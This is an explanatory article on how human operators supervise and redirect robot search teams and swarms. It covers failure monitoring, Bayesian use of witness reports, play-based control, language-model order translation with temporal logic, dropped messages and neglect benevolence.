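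Failures can get less scrutiny when a robot is confident but wrong. Agrawal and Cleland-Huang left out the detailed explanation when a drone was confident in its decision, to reduce the amount of information viewers had to process. In one mission, two confident drones reported events and one was wrong. Only two of the seven experienced viewers caught the error.

Using several monitors leaves fewer failures undetected. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes Sentinel, which combines a detector for erratic behaviour with one for lack of progress on the task, but acknowledges that some failures may not fit either category. Neither detector would flag a robot that works smoothly and steadily at the wrong task.

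Robots can also check on each other. In *Bugs with Features*, they pause now and then because a stationary robot can more easily see which of its neighbours have stopped moving. This can help reveal a broken robot, but it won't show that the swarm has divided, because a robot in one half will see only healthy neighbours.

An operator can catch some of the remaining failures by watching the team's results instead of individual robots, which is how the trapped robot in the damaged building was discovered. Software can calculate how much new ground the team covers per minute, how much it covers twice and how many robots remain in contact, and the number of figures is the same for four robots as for 100. But a team can map the wrong floor as fast as the right one, so only someone who knows which floor it should be searching will notice the mistake.

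## What can a person know that the robots cannot?

No monitor would have raised an alert before the witness phoned the van about the basement, because nothing was wrong with the robots. They only lacked out-of-band information, which Kolling and colleagues describe as information that the autonomous system cannot access but that is useful for improving performance.

Both conditions matter. If the robots have a fact in their data and mishandle it, as CSIRO's robots did with the gigantic frontiers, the autonomy is at fault and the fact isn't out of band. And a fact that wouldn't change what the robots should do isn't worth the operator's time. Whether the robots have access to a fact also depends on the system. The witness's call is out of band for these robots only because nobody has connected the phone to their software, so some of the operator's advantage may be temporary.

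### Four kinds of missing information

| Kind | In the damaged building | What else could supply it | What would still need a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observation by another channel | A witness saw two people run to the basement | More cameras, or software that transcribes calls | Seeing and reporting what no sensor recorded |
| Local and background knowledge | Staff shelter in the workshop because of its thick walls | Records of past searches, or a language model | Habits that nobody has written down |
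| Other people's plans | A crew will close the north stairwell in ten minutes | A feed from the crew's planning system | Plans made by word of mouth |
| What is wanted or permitted | The commander bars robots from the chemical store | A digital map of restricted areas | The decision itself |

Observations look the easiest to replace, since a sensor in the right place would have recorded the same thing. Software can also do more of the work once somebody has reported a clue. *A Joint LLM and Optimization Agent Solution for Drone Scheduling* (2026) describes a system in which a language model, the kind of software behind chatbots, turns clues into a priority map for search drones. In simulation, the system found all five victims under each of five random seeds, taking an average of 3.8 search cycles per victim. Three methods that did not use the clues, including a back-and-forth "lawnmower"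 sweep, ran out of energy before they found anyone. The model needed the clues as input, so the result shows their value at least as much as the model's.

Engineers have already built much background knowledge into search software. *Terrain-Aware Thompson Sampling for Multi-Drone Search and Rescue* (2026) divides the land into cells 30 metres across and gives each one a probability based on its terrain, its distance from the missing person's last known position, and the direction of the person's destination. *Spatial-Semantic Reasoning using Large Language Models for Efficient UAV Search Operations* (2026) uses a language model to estimate how likely the target is to be near each object a drone detects. If the most promising object passes a threshold, the drone searches thoroughly around it.

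This works for general knowledge, such as the idea that people shelter in basements, which a language model may well produce. But the model can't report that a particular basement flooded last winter unless someone has written that down where the software can find it. Even the terrain method needs a last known location and a destination, which usually come from someone who knew the missing person.

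A robot's sensors cannot detect other people's plans, so a stairwell that someone plans to close in ten minutes looks like any other open stairwell. A data feed can supply such plans if the people who make them record them in a form the robots can read. Waymo did something similar when it built information about power outages into its driverless cars. But each feed covers only the events its designers thought of, and in a disaster people often make plans over the radio and change them minutes later.

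Permission differs from the other kinds of knowledge because someone also has to grant it. *Cognitive Guardrails for Open-World Decision Making in Autonomous Drone Swarms* (2025) describes one stage of the software that checks a proposed search plan for problems. In one example, it flags a flight into prohibited airspace and calls for immediate authorisation. Software can look up the restriction and might correctly predict that the authorities would agree to an exception, but the drones would not have permission until someone gave it.

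### A witness and four zones

Suppose the building has four zones, and the robots' map gives the probability that a missing person is in zones 1 to 4 as 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, respectively. A witness says the person is in zone 3. Witnesses like this one are right 80% of the time, and when wrong, they are equally likely to name any of the three incorrect zones.

By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, each zone's new probability is proportional to its old probability times the chance that the witness would name zone 3 if the person were really there. That chance is 0.8 for zone 3 itself and 0.2/3, or about 0.067, for each of the others:

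| Zone | Before the call | Chance of this report | Product | After the call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.067 | 0.027 | 0.125 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.067 | 0.020 | 0.094 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.160 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 0.067 | 0.007 | 0.031 |

The products add up to 0.213, and dividing each by this total gives the last column. If a sweep always reveals anyone in the zone, robots that start with zone 3 will sweep 1.4 zones on average before they find the person. If they ignored the call and kept their original order, they would sweep an average of 2.7 zones.

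The witness only has to be right more than 40% of the time for zone 3 to become the best place to start. A call naming zone 1 would have raised that zone's probability to 0.89 without changing the search, because the robots were going there first anyway.

Suppose the witness also told a police officer, who radios the same story to the van. If the software counts this as a second, independent report, the probability for zone 3 rises from 0.75 to about 0.97. That would be right if two people had each seen the missing person, but both reports come from the same witness, so the probability should stay at 0.75.

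If the witness was wrong, this mistake keeps the robots searching the wrong zone for longer. Suppose a sweep has a 90% chance of finding a person who is in the zone. After an empty sweep of zone 3, the probability that the person is there should fall from 0.75 to 0.23, and the robots should move on to zone 1, which is now at 0.38. With the report counted twice, zone 3 is still at 0.78, so the robots sweep it again. If the software had treated the witness as infallible, zone 3 would stay at 1 after every empty sweep, and the robots would never leave. Storing the original observer with each report would prevent the double counting, but only if the officer mentions where the story came from.

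### Putting the information into the software

A probability map is a good way to record the witness's call because the robots can weigh the call against what they find later. But the map needs a number for how reliable the witness is, and not every robot team plans from one.

CSIRO's operators marked priority regions instead. Robinson and colleagues report that operators intervened partly because they had "higher-order knowledge" of which areas were likely to yield most. An operator needs no statistics to mark a region, and the robots' bidding for tasks determines which of them goes there. But the region records a preference without the reason for it, so the software has little basis for deciding when new findings should override that preference.

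The operator can also draw a density, which sets how the robots divide their time. Meyer, Prabhakar and colleagues (2022), in *Scale-Invariant Specifications for Human-Swarm Systems*, developed this approach for OFFSET, a DARPA programme on robot swarms. The operator shades a map on a touchscreen, using blue for areas to explore and green for areas to avoid. If the operator uses both, the software gives blue areas a value of 1, green areas 0 and everything else 0.5, then scales the values into a distribution.

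The robots follow the distribution by ergodic control, which means that the share of time they spend in each area should match its share of the density. The software describes both the drawing and the robots' past movements as sums of smooth waves. Each robot then steers so as to reduce the mismatch between the two:

E = q Σ Λₖ(cₖ − φₖ)²

Here φₖ is the strength of wave k in the operator's drawing, and cₖ is its strength in the record of where the robots have spent their time. The weights Λₖ make broad patterns count for more than fine detail, and q is a scaling constant. The robots only need to exchange their cₖ values, and the operator can use the same drawing for any number of robots. In simulation, swarms of 10, 25 and 50 all matched one drawing after about 1,200 seconds. In a field test in December 2019, hardware problems cut a team of four real rovers to two, and the remaining two still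 followed the operator's drawings.

A density differs from a probability map, even if the numbers are identical, because it sets the share of time the robots spend in each zone. Four robots have 120 robot-minutes in half an hour. If the operator entered the revised probabilities from the witness example as a density, the robots would spend 90 of those minutes in zone 3, 15 in zone 1, about 11 in zone 2 and 4 in zone 4. That could make sense if people were moving around. But if one thorough sweep of zone 3 takes 20 robot-minutes and finds nobody, most of the other 70 are wasted. The robots keep following the density until the operator changes it, and Meyer and colleagues leave automatic updates from the robots' own sensors to future work.

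An area that robots must never enter needs a constraint. Shading it green doesn't guarantee that they stay out, because the formula measures how robots spend their time, and a quick crossing adds little to the mismatch. To keep robots out of a store full of explosive vapour, the path planner has to reject every route through it, however promising the area behind it looks. But if an operator closes off the wrong room, the robots won't search it or collect the evidence that would expose the mistake.

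### People as sensors

Several experiments have measured what a person's reports add to a robot's search. In *Closed-loop Bayesian Semantic Data Fusion for Collaborative Human-Autonomy Target Search* (2018), a real robot pursued a target indoors while a person described what they could see. The software planned the robot's movements and its questions for the person together. Combining the person's answers with the robot's sensor data helped it intercept the target more efficiently, and the method still worked when the person made occasional mistakes.

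*HARPS* (2021) describes a larger test with human volunteers in a three-dimensional simulation. The volunteers could sketch areas on the map and describe where the target was in relation to those areas. They could also report conditions that affected how the robot or the target moved, such as difficult ground. On average, the robot captured the target about twice as often with their help as it did alone.

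*Spatial Language Likelihood Grounding Network for Bayesian Fusion of Human-Robot Observations* (2025) compared four versions of a search for a suspicious bag, in which the robot used its own sensors, a person's reports, both or neither. The person watched surveillance cameras and sent sentences such as "The bag is near Building 7." Combining the two sources overcame the limitations of using either alone. But the person's advantage came from cameras that the robot had no link to, and a data connection might close that gap.

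Human reports and a robot's own sensors complement each other partly because they cover different distances. In simulations for *Probabilistic Semantic Data Association for Collaborative Human-Robot Sensing* (2021), a rover using only its own object detector tended to miss objects along its route unless they were directly in front of it. The human reports were much vaguer but covered a wider area, so the rover could use them to get close enough for its detector to work.

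These experiments paired people with a single robot, so they don't show how much the same reports would help a team. A tip about where to start is less valuable to four robots, because they can check several places at once. A team can also act on a tip without abandoning the rest of the search, so a wrong tip sets the search back less.

### How far to believe the report

In the witness example, the 80% was given. The 2018 indoor experiment also assumed that the software had the person's error rates in advance, along with the map and the number of targets. *HARPS* models how accurate the operator is and how often they are available to report, and spreads the chance of error over the other possible reports.

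Spreading the errors evenly is convenient, but real mistakes tend to follow a pattern. Suppose the witness confuses only zones 2 and 3, and reports one in five people who are in zone 2 as being in zone 3. The probability of zone 3 is then 0.73, almost the same as with evenly spread errors, but zone 2 rises to 0.27 and replaces zone 1 as the obvious place to look next.

The software can estimate how likely each report is to be correct, rather than relying only on a general error rate. *Probabilistic Semantic Data Association for Collaborative Human-Robot Sensing* compares this approach with simpler ones. When the software assumed the person was always right, none of 20 simulated missions succeeded, because false reports shifted probability away from the real targets. A method that allowed for doubt about which target a report referred to, but not for false reports, could recover when there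 were several targets. When only one target was left, the rover often got stuck in the wrong area. The full method, which also allowed for false reports, avoided this problem.

Software can also learn an operator's reliability during the mission. In a simulation for *Bayesian Online Learning for Human-assisted Target Localization* (2023), two operators drew areas where they thought the target was. Just ten human observations helped compensate for missed detections and faulty sensor measurements. The software raised its reliability estimate for the operator who drew small, correct areas and lowered it for the one who drew large areas, even though those were correct too. This is partly reasonable, because a large area is more likely to contain the target by chance. But the estimate then mixes how truthful operators are with how precise they are, so a truthful but cautious operator would score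 badly.

A bigger problem is that the software has to judge the drawings partly by its own estimate of the target's position. Information from outside the robots' sensors is most valuable when it contradicts that estimate. If the software trusts people more when their reports match its estimate, it may discount a correct report just when a high-confidence estimate has the robots searching the wrong place. Trusting people by default isn't safe either. Remote assistants for driverless cars, for example, have given wrong advice. It would be better to judge people by comparing their earlier reports with what the robots found when they arrived, though a search may end before there are enough reports to compare.

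### What the operator can't see

People also lack much of the information the robots have. The robots' sensors record their surroundings continuously, while the operator may get a map and a few pictures over a slow link. During one hands-off run, a CSIRO operator thought the robots were choosing paths that would leave them too little time to cover the course. They covered it quickly, and he admitted that he had "predicted incorrectly". If the rules had let him act on his prediction, he might have redirected robots that were doing well.

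*Human-Swarm Robot Interaction with Different Awareness Constraints* (Kapellmann Zafra, 2018) measured what happens when operators lose their overview. Participants had ten minutes to gather 25 simulated robots into one group, in an arena where two walls stopped robots in different sections from detecting each other. Some participants had an overhead view for their first trial. In all other trials, participants could connect to only one robot at a time and check its proximity sensors, a small camera picture and a count of the robots grouped around it. All had seen a map of the arena beforehand.

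| Condition | Robots in the largest group |
|---|---|
| No operator | 42% |
| Software giving random commands | 48% |
| Untrained operators, overhead view | 90% |
| Untrained operators, restricted view | 45–59% |
| Operators with an hour's training, restricted view | 57–69% |
| Experts, restricted view | 76–99% |

The ranges give the lowest and highest averages for a single trial. With the restricted view, untrained operators did not do significantly better than random commands. Having had the overhead view once didn't help either, since the group that gathered 90% of the robots with it gathered only 49% in the next trial. Training did help, and the trained operators and experts spent more of their time requesting sensor data and less driving robots. But each of those groups had only three people, and the experts came from the team that developed the system.

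In a second experiment, 50 people supervised six simulated robots that were pushing objects together. Two of the eight objects were behind a wall, in a hidden area that the robots could reach through a narrow gap. Eight of the 17 people told to find the missing objects in the hidden area got a robot into it. The other 33 people received only a hint, either that there were eight objects or that the arena might have changed. Six of them got a robot into the area, and two of those six never realised it. Six robots wandering at random found the area in 57% of runs, but they did not also have to push objects.

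Nine of the 33 people who got only a hint took a clear picture of the gap but never sent a robot through it. They had the robots' data on their screens, but nobody had told them there was anything behind the wall.

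## How is a change of mission conveyed to robots already at work?

The witness's call changed where the robots searched, and the operator could pass it on by raising a priority on the map. The incident commander's switch from survivors to a gas leak is harder to pass on because the robots are partway through tasks they took on for the old mission, and some of those tasks still matter.

### Command, goal and intent

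A command specifies an action, such as driving to the boiler room. A goal specifies a result but not the method, such as locating the source of the gas. Intent also includes why the result matters and what limits apply. Here, the commander wants the building to be safe enough for crews to enter, so a robot that ignited the gas while locating the leak would violate the intent even though it achieved the goal.

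If rubble blocks the way to the boiler room, a robot given only the command can do nothing more. One that also knows the goal is to find the source of the gas can look for another route or measure the gas from the corridor. Tracing the gas to an open valve meets that goal, but whether the robot should then close the valve depends on the intent behind the mission.

The order "find the gas leak" doesn't say what should happen to the tasks already running:

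| Running task | What the commander would probably want |
|---|---|
| Searching the second floor for survivors by camera | Stop |
| Mapping the rest of the basement | Continue, because the gas search needs the map too |
| Carrying a radio relay to the stairwell | Continue |
| Climbing a slope of loose rubble | Reach firm ground, then stop |
| Keeping off the unsafe staircase | Continue, because nobody has lifted the ban |

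The commander also leaves out anything a firefighter would take for granted. For example, a robot that happens to see a person should still report it after the search for people has ended, and no robot should force a metal door in a room full of gas. Software follows such rules only if the operator states them or a developer anticipated them.

### Four ways to steer a swarm

Kolling and colleagues describe four ways to influence a swarm, which has no task list from which an operator could delete entries.

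The operator can choose a behaviour from a library, such as "disperse" or "gather", and the robots follow local rules to carry it out until the next instruction. In a 2013 foraging experiment, Kolling and three other researchers compared this with placing virtual beacons that made nearby robots carry out a behaviour. The same behaviours were available both ways, and untrained operators did better when they chose behaviours directly. They still did worse than a simple autonomous swarm on open ground, although they adapted better among obstacles. The method also works only if the library contains a suitable behaviour, and one such as "gather" wouldn't help robots find gas.

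Changing the parameters of the robots' rules gives finer control. One well-known model of animal groups uses much the same three rules as Reynolds's simulated birds, but each rule applies only to neighbours within its own zone. The group mills about, circles in a ring or travels together depending on the sizes of these zones. An operator could turn a ring into a travelling flock by changing these sizes. But the effect is indirect, and the same sizes can produce different results if the robots start out differently.

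Kolling and colleagues found no experiment in which people steered a swarm this way. In the closest test, the operator specified the swarm's overall radius and the maximum distance between robots, and software learned how to achieve a desired behaviour. The software ran in simulation and on six real robots, but its developers reported no trial with human subjects. Another proposal gave simulated drones adjustable "personalities", including a conformity setting that determined whether a drone followed the operator's suggestions about where to find targets. That proposal had no user study either.

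The third method changes the robots' surroundings, usually virtually, with tools such as beacons and virtual pheromones, which are digital versions of the scent trails that ants leave. Operators have used virtual pheromones to control up to 50,000 simulated robots. Kolling, Nunnally and Lewis's *Towards Human Control of Robot Swarms* identifies persistence as the main difference between choosing a behaviour and placing a beacon in its foraging experiment. To choose a behaviour, the operator must select a group of robots, while a beacon passively influences any robot that comes near. A "keep away" beacon at the boiler room would thus affect a robot that arrived an hour later. This persistence is a weakness when the mission changes, because a beacon that attracts robots to a likely spot for survivors will keep attracting them until somebody removes it.

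An operator can redirect a team by steering a few leader robots and relying on their neighbours to follow. In one set of experiments, neighbours either recognised the leader and copied its heading, or averaged its heading with those of the other robots. Suppose a robot has nine neighbours heading north and one leader heading east. It turns east if it recognises the leader, but only about six degrees at first if it averages all ten headings. Operators had better control when the robots recognised the leader, but averaging worked better when the robots' sensors were very inaccurate. Steering a leader continuously takes more training and attention than sending an occasional command.

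A robot outside the swarm can also influence it, as a sheepdog influences a flock. In *Mediating Human-Swarm Interactions Through a Robot Helper*, Yadav, Jörg and Jain (2026) had 24 people in virtual reality herd 25 simulated animals into a pen within 90 seconds, using a helper robot that the animals moved away from. People drove the helper by joystick in one interface and pressed buttons for "flank left", "flank right", "drive" and "stop" in the other, where the helper worked out its own path around the edge of the flock.

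People penned about 20 animals with the named commands and about 10 with the joystick, and found the commands less demanding. The loosely bound flock was harder to herd, partly because it split. One stray could shift the flock's calculated centre enough to mislead the helper, so the researchers made the software ignore groups of fewer than three. The buttons also gave people no good way to handle a split. Fourteen of the 24 people said their ideal system would combine commands with direct steering.

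### Plays

A play is a named tactic for several robots, with settings that the operator can adjust. Julie Adams, who helped develop one of the two large systems in DARPA's OFFSET programme, likens plays to those a quarterback uses in American football, in an interview for Oregon State University's *How many robots can a single human supervise?*

In the system Taranta and colleagues built for OFFSET, the operator draws a symbol on the map to call up a play. A circle, for example, starts an overhead scan. The operator can set the altitude, the spacing between waypoints and the number of drones. The software applies the scan to the nearest area marked for exploration and divides that area into tasks, which the robots bid for based on their own position, battery and condition. The play's icon is blue while the play is running, then turns green if it succeeds or red if it fails.

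Operators can also chain plays together. At the final field exercise in 2021, one mission began with a scan by three fixed-wing aircraft. After a minute, quadcopters started scanning three areas, and a minute later two groups of ground vehicles set off north along routes the operator had drawn. This opening took nine plays, including three timers, and 14 areas, routes and points on the map.

The operator changes the mission by scribbling over a play's icon, which cancels the play and every task it has started. This is quick, but the software has no record of which tasks would still be useful for a new goal. If one play covered both the camera search and the radio relays, cancelling it would stop both, so an operator who expects the mission to change should keep tasks with different purposes in separate plays. In a chain, a play normally fails if the one before it fails, unless the operator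 has added a condition such as "if either of these succeeds".

The swarm commander set objectives, drew up the plan and changed it as reports came in, but gave the robots no direct orders. The swarm operator turned the plan into plays and told the commander what the swarm could realistically do. A third person, the health engineer, looked after faulty robots and the network. This division lets a commander announce a new objective without knowing which plays it affects, but the operator must understand the commander's intent well enough to choose the plays.

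The other OFFSET team combined the two roles. *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) describes a single swarm commander who launched prepared mission plans and issued extra tactics from a virtual-reality headset. Software called a dispatcher could pick suitable vehicles near the target, so the commander didn't have to name them. Mission plans were divided into phases, which let planners build in the changes they expected. A typical first phase gathered information about the buildings, and the commander used it to decide what to search in the second.

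Plays work less well for changes that nobody expected. The gas search would need a play that sends robots with gas sensors into every room. If the library doesn't have one, someone must write it or the operator must use waypoints instead. Even when a suitable play exists, the robots may not be able to carry it out. Taranta's team had plays for entering buildings, but position and sensor errors often kept the ground vehicles out, so the team mostly took part in the first phase of the exercise, reconnaissance.

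### A spoken order, step by step

Language models may be able to handle orders that aren't in any library, but they can also produce plans with steps in the wrong order or actions that no robot can perform. *Melding LLM and temporal logic for reliable human-swarm collaboration in complex environments* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) combines a language model with temporal logic, a mathematical notation for what must happen and in what order.

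Suppose the operator says: "Check every room for gas. If you find a leak, close the valve. Stay out of the boiler room until the valve is closed." A system like theirs would handle the order as follows.

1. The tablet turns the speech into text.
2. The system translates the order into a formula. For two rooms, it might be:

   ◇room₁ ∧ ◇room₂ ∧ □(leak → ◇valve) ∧ (¬boiler U valve)

In the mission formula, ◇ means "eventually", □ "always", ∧ "and", → "if, then", ¬ "not" and U "until". The formula requires the robots to visit each room and close the valve after any leak, and it bans the boiler room until the valve is closed. The system converts the formula into an automaton, a diagram of the mission's possible stages and the steps allowed between them. It keeps only plans that lead from the first stage to an acceptable end, so it rejects any plan that starts with the boiler room. A central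 computer divides the tasks among groups of robots. A language model then breaks each task into steps, using a library of earlier plans and a list of what the robots can do. If a task needs a tool that nobody has found yet, the model adds a search for it. An optimiser assigns the steps to robots and updates the schedule as they work. The operator reviews the results and can correct a misidentified object, discuss the plan with the language model, drag a task to another robot or draw an area to explore. While the robots work, the software tracks the mission's stage and can detect when it can no longer reach an acceptable end.

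The automaton checks the plan against the formula, but only a person can check the formula against what the commander meant. In English, "stay out until the valve is closed" doesn't imply that anyone will close it, but in standard temporal logic it does, so the robots must close the valve even if there is no leak. The word "eventually" sets no deadline. Chen and colleagues' scheduler is designed to finish quickly, but nothing in this formula makes a gas leak more urgent than an empty room.

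### What the test showed

Chen and colleagues tested their system with 40 simulated robots that fought fires, rescued casualties, repaired equipment and contained leaks in a chemical plant. They ran ten trials at each of three levels of difficulty and compared the results with those of seven other planning systems. Their system completed 96% of its tasks, compared with 76% for the best alternative, a relative improvement of 26%. It finished 72.6 tasks on average, compared with 31.3 for the runner-up. Systems in which a language model wrote the robots' actions directly completed less than 26% of their tasks. Most of these systems' errors came from breaking tasks into steps or assigning the steps to robots.

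In a separate experiment, 18 volunteers, only three of them experts, planned missions with and without the system. With it, non-experts made a plan in 48 seconds instead of 101, and all participants intervened 77% less often. The abstract reports a 49% drop in "physiological stress", but in the text that figure comes from a workload questionnaire. The stress measure based on heart rate and skin response fell by about 11%.

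The team also tested eight real robots on a model industrial site measuring 16 by 14 metres. In ten minutes the robots completed all eight tasks, including putting out fires and sealing a leaking tank, but three operators each had to intervene 16 times on average. In the 11-minute simulation, a single operator made 140 inputs, or about one every five seconds. The system clearly takes less work than planning by hand, but it still needs frequent operator input rather than a single order.

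Some of that human work was essential. When the researchers removed the operator's checks in simulation, the average number of completed tasks fell from 97.6 to 57.4. The language model on the tablets in the real-robot trial succeeded 85% of the time in a separate test of task reasoning, so the operators may well have corrected some of its plans.

### What such systems misread

Software that relays orders to robots sometimes misreads them in obvious ways. *SwarmChat* (Eumi, Abbass and Marcus, 2025) describes a system that accepts typed and spoken orders for a group of robots. When a user entered "run right", the part that identifies the user's intent reported "Patrol mode activated", while another part passed on "run right" correctly. The intent step relies on keyword rules, with "patrol" triggering one response and "go" another, so the error is little evidence about language models themselves.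 It does show that two parts of one system can interpret the same order differently, and that an operator may see a correct message from one part when another has misread the order.

Misreadings of priority are harder to spot. In the trial with real robots, Chen and colleagues' formula put rescuing casualties before firefighting. Seven minutes in, a ground robot found another injured person, but its group had no robot that could help. The system passed the rescue to a second group and scheduled it after the fire that group was already fighting, so the rescue started 70 seconds later. Finishing the fire first might have been right, since an abandoned fire can spread. But a commander who had said "casualties first" might have expected the robots to leave the fire immediately. The order didn't cover whether a new casualty should interrupt a running task, so the robots followed the software's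 default.

An operator can catch this kind of error if the confirmation screen lists what will stop, what will continue and what will wait. Repeating the order in its original words wouldn't help, because the error is in how the order was interpreted.

### When only some of the robots get the order

Even a perfectly translated order may not reach every robot. Adams and colleagues' vehicles needed line of sight to the base station and sometimes lost contact. Taranta and colleagues found large radio dead zones among concrete buildings when they used ordinary Wi-Fi, so they switched to a network in which robots relay each other's messages. Chen and colleagues assume a continuous, perfect link, and acknowledge that this assumption is a serious limitation in a disaster.

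Suppose two of the four robots in the damaged building receive the order to search for gas while the other two are out of contact behind thick concrete in the basement, still looking for survivors. The basement robots waste some time, and they can also mislead the others. One of them checks a storeroom by camera, sees nobody and marks the room as finished. When it regains contact, its map merges with the team's, and the robots searching for gas skip the storeroom. Every robot has followed its orders, but the storeroom has not been checked for gas. To prevent this, the map has to record what each room was searched for.

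It is worse for a robot to miss a new ban than a new goal, because a robot that hasn't received the warning about the gas may drive into the boiler room. Tasks that need two robots can also fail if only one receives the change, because it may wait at the valve for a partner that is still searching for survivors on another floor.

Large teams are especially likely to end up split between the old mission and the new one. If each robot has an independent 99% chance of receiving an order, the order reaches all four robots in the building 96% of the time, but all 174 vehicles in OFFSET's largest test only 17% of the time. Sending the order a second time raises that 17% to 98%, but only if the losses are random. A robot in a dead zone will probably miss both messages.

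Taranta and colleagues' network numbers its important messages and regularly broadcasts the latest number, so a robot that regains contact can detect that it missed a message and ask for it to be resent. Each robot also keeps reporting its current job, which can show that it is still working on the old mission. The operator's display marks a robot as out of contact after seven seconds of silence. During that silence, the operator can't tell whether the robot missed the order or received it and couldn't reply.

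Chen and colleagues suggest having robots meet at agreed places and times to exchange data when they can't rely on the radio. If they meet every ten minutes, an order could take up to ten minutes to reach the last robot, and the operator has to decide whether the robots that already have it should wait. For the gas search, they should start at once, because if two robots start late, the worst result is probably some repeated work, as long as the map keeps the two kinds of search apart. But if the order is to lift a beam off a trapped person, no robot should start lifting until every robot needed has confirmed.

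## Why can the right command at the wrong time do harm?

An order that reaches every robot and means exactly what the commander intended can still set a mission back if the robots have not finished responding to the previous one. This is mainly a problem for swarms, which have no task list to edit, so a new command acts on whatever arrangement the robots are in when it arrives.

### Neglect tolerance and neglect benevolence

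Neglect tolerance is how long a robot keeps performing acceptably without attention. The concept is based on the assumption that robots get worse when left alone, so the operator should return to each one before its performance drops too far. But in *Neglect Benevolence in Human Control of Swarms in the Presence of Latency*, Walker, Nunnally and colleagues (2012) found that a swarm can do better if the operator waits after one command before giving the next. They called this neglect benevolence.

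A swarm can need time to settle after a command, but if the operator waits too long to send another, the swarm may wander somewhere useless or stop responding to the command the operator was saving. Ashcraft, Goodrich and Crandall, in *Moderating Operator Influence in Human-Swarm Systems*, simulated robots that chose a site the way honeybees choose a nest. One type of beacon attracted only robots that were still exploring. Few robots were exploring late in a run, so the beacon had most of its influence near the start.

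### How a flock splits

Walker, Nunnally and colleagues (2012), in *Investigating Neglect Benevolence and Communication Latency During Human-Swarm Interaction*, simulated a flock of 40 robots that shows why a swarm needs time. It responded to a change of direction like this:

1. The operator broadcasts a heading. Each robot's sense of direction is off by a different amount, so they set out on different headings.
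2. Every two seconds, each robot averages its heading with those of its neighbours within four metres.
3. If the robots stay in range of each other for long enough, the whole flock ends up moving the same way, though not always exactly the way the operator wanted.

A new heading command brings the errors back. Suppose two robots are side by side, three metres apart, and their headings diverge by 60 degrees. At the simulated speed of half a metre per second, they reach the four-metre limit in two seconds, about when the next round of averaging is due. If enough neighbours lose contact this way, the flock splits into unconnected groups. Each group settles on its own heading, and the groups keep moving apart. The flock may have several rounds of averaging to recover from a single change of direction, but an operator who changes the heading every few seconds keeps interrupting the recovery. Kolling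 and colleagues add that slow coordination, errors in sensing or motion, and outside disturbances make a split more likely.

The operator could also order the robots to correct their spacing, which drew distant neighbours together and pushed close ones apart. This helped keep the flock together, but it too could come at the wrong time. The robots estimated their neighbours' headings by watching them move, and those estimates became less accurate when all the robots were adjusting their spacing. The researchers therefore let the operator decide when to apply the correction.

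### The best moment to switch

In *Neglect Benevolence in Human Control of Robotic Swarms*, Nagavalli, Luo and colleagues (2014) formally defined neglect benevolence, proved that it occurs in a class of linear time-invariant systems and gave an algorithm for finding the best time to act. In a linear time-invariant system, the state's rate of change is a weighted sum of the current state and the input, with fixed weights. The state of a swarm might be the positions of all its robots.

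If the aim is to reach a new goal as soon as possible, the total time after a wait of w seconds is:

T(w) = w + C(x(w))

Here x(w) is the state the swarm has reached under the old command when the new one arrives, and C is the time it then needs to settle at the new goal. Neglect benevolence exists when a positive wait makes T smaller than no wait would.

A system whose state is a single number can show the effect. The number starts at 16. The old command drives it towards 0 at a rate of 2 per second, so the remaining distance shrinks as e⁻²ᵗ. The new command drives it towards 1 at a rate of 0.5 per second, and the system counts as settled when it stays within 0.1 of 1. If the number is a distance d from 1, the new command takes 2 ln(d/0.1) seconds to settle the system. If the operator switches at once, d is 15 and settling takes 10.0 seconds.

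| Wait before the new command | State when it arrives | Time to settle afterwards | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 16 | 10.0 s | 10.0 s |
| 1 s | 2.17 | 4.9 s | 5.9 s |
| 1.39 s | 1.00 | 0 s | 1.4 s |
| 3 s | 0.04 | 4.5 s | 7.5 s |

The old command moves the number past the goal of 1 on its way to 0, so an operator who switches as it passes 1 only has to hold it there. The best wait is 1.34 seconds, when the number first comes within 0.1 of the goal. Any wait of up to about 5.4 seconds is better than none, but most of the gain depends on good timing. A wait of 1.5 seconds, only slightly too long, brings the total time to 2.9 seconds, about twice the minimum.

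Waiting helps in this example partly because the old command works four times as fast as the new one. But if both worked at 2 per second, waiting would still cut the total time from 2.5 seconds to 1.3. The number slows down as it approaches its target, so it reaches 1 sooner when it is heading for 0.

The effect is so general for a similar reason. Suppose two commands differ only in their goals, and the goals are further apart than the tolerance. Tracing the old command's path backwards from the new goal leads to a state far behind it. A swarm that starts there and keeps following the old command will pass through the new goal. If the operator had switched commands at the start, the swarm would still be short of the new goal at that moment, by nearly the whole distance between the two goals. So there is always at least one state from which the swarm reaches the new goal sooner if the operator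 waits before switching.

Sycara (2016), in *Robust Human Interaction with Robotic Swarms*, states the result for all stable linear time-invariant systems. Her definition requires only that some states benefit from waiting, so the result does not show that waiting always helps. If the number in the example had started at 0.5, the old command would have been moving it away from 1, and the operator should have switched immediately. The result also does not strictly cover the flock, because the weights change when robots move out of range of each other.

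In one simulation from Sycara's slides, a command sent as soon as the goal changed split the swarm, and only four robots arrived. When the operator delayed the same command, all the robots arrived. In another simulation from the slides, the best time to order a change of formation was 20.6 seconds into the run, and 10.0 seconds was too early. Sometimes waiting is the only way to meet a deadline. In the one-number example, with five seconds to settle, switching at once would fail, but waiting a second and a half would succeed. *Neglect Benevolence in Human Control of Robotic Swarms* (Thome, 2014) demonstrated the principle with formation changes on TurtleBots, which are small, wheeled physical robots, but most of the evidence still comes from simulation.

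Timing can change where a swarm ends up. Suppose two robots on a line, at 0 and 10, repeatedly move to the midpoint between them. They meet at 5 if they move at the same time, but converge at about 6.7 if they take turns and the robot at 0 goes first. A thesis abstract published by Carnegie Mellon University reports a similar effect in an adversarial setting, where changing only the timing of some robots' updates influenced the point the whole swarm agreed on.

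### What delay does to an operator

A slow radio link makes timing harder because the operator sees old information and their commands arrive late. Walker and colleagues tested this with 21 people, who guided the flock around a 100-metre-square area containing 40 targets. A target counted only if at least six robots detected it at once, so a fragmented flock could miss targets it passed over. Participants had ten minutes of training and a worksheet showing roughly how many targets were in each region.

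Each operator did one mission without delay and two with a delay of ten seconds in each direction. By the time a command arrived in the delayed missions, the robots would have travelled ten metres from where the screen showed them. One of the delayed missions had a predictive display, which drew a lighter shadow ahead of each robot to show where it would be when a new command reached it. If the operator had already sent a command, the prediction stopped at the point where the robots would receive it.

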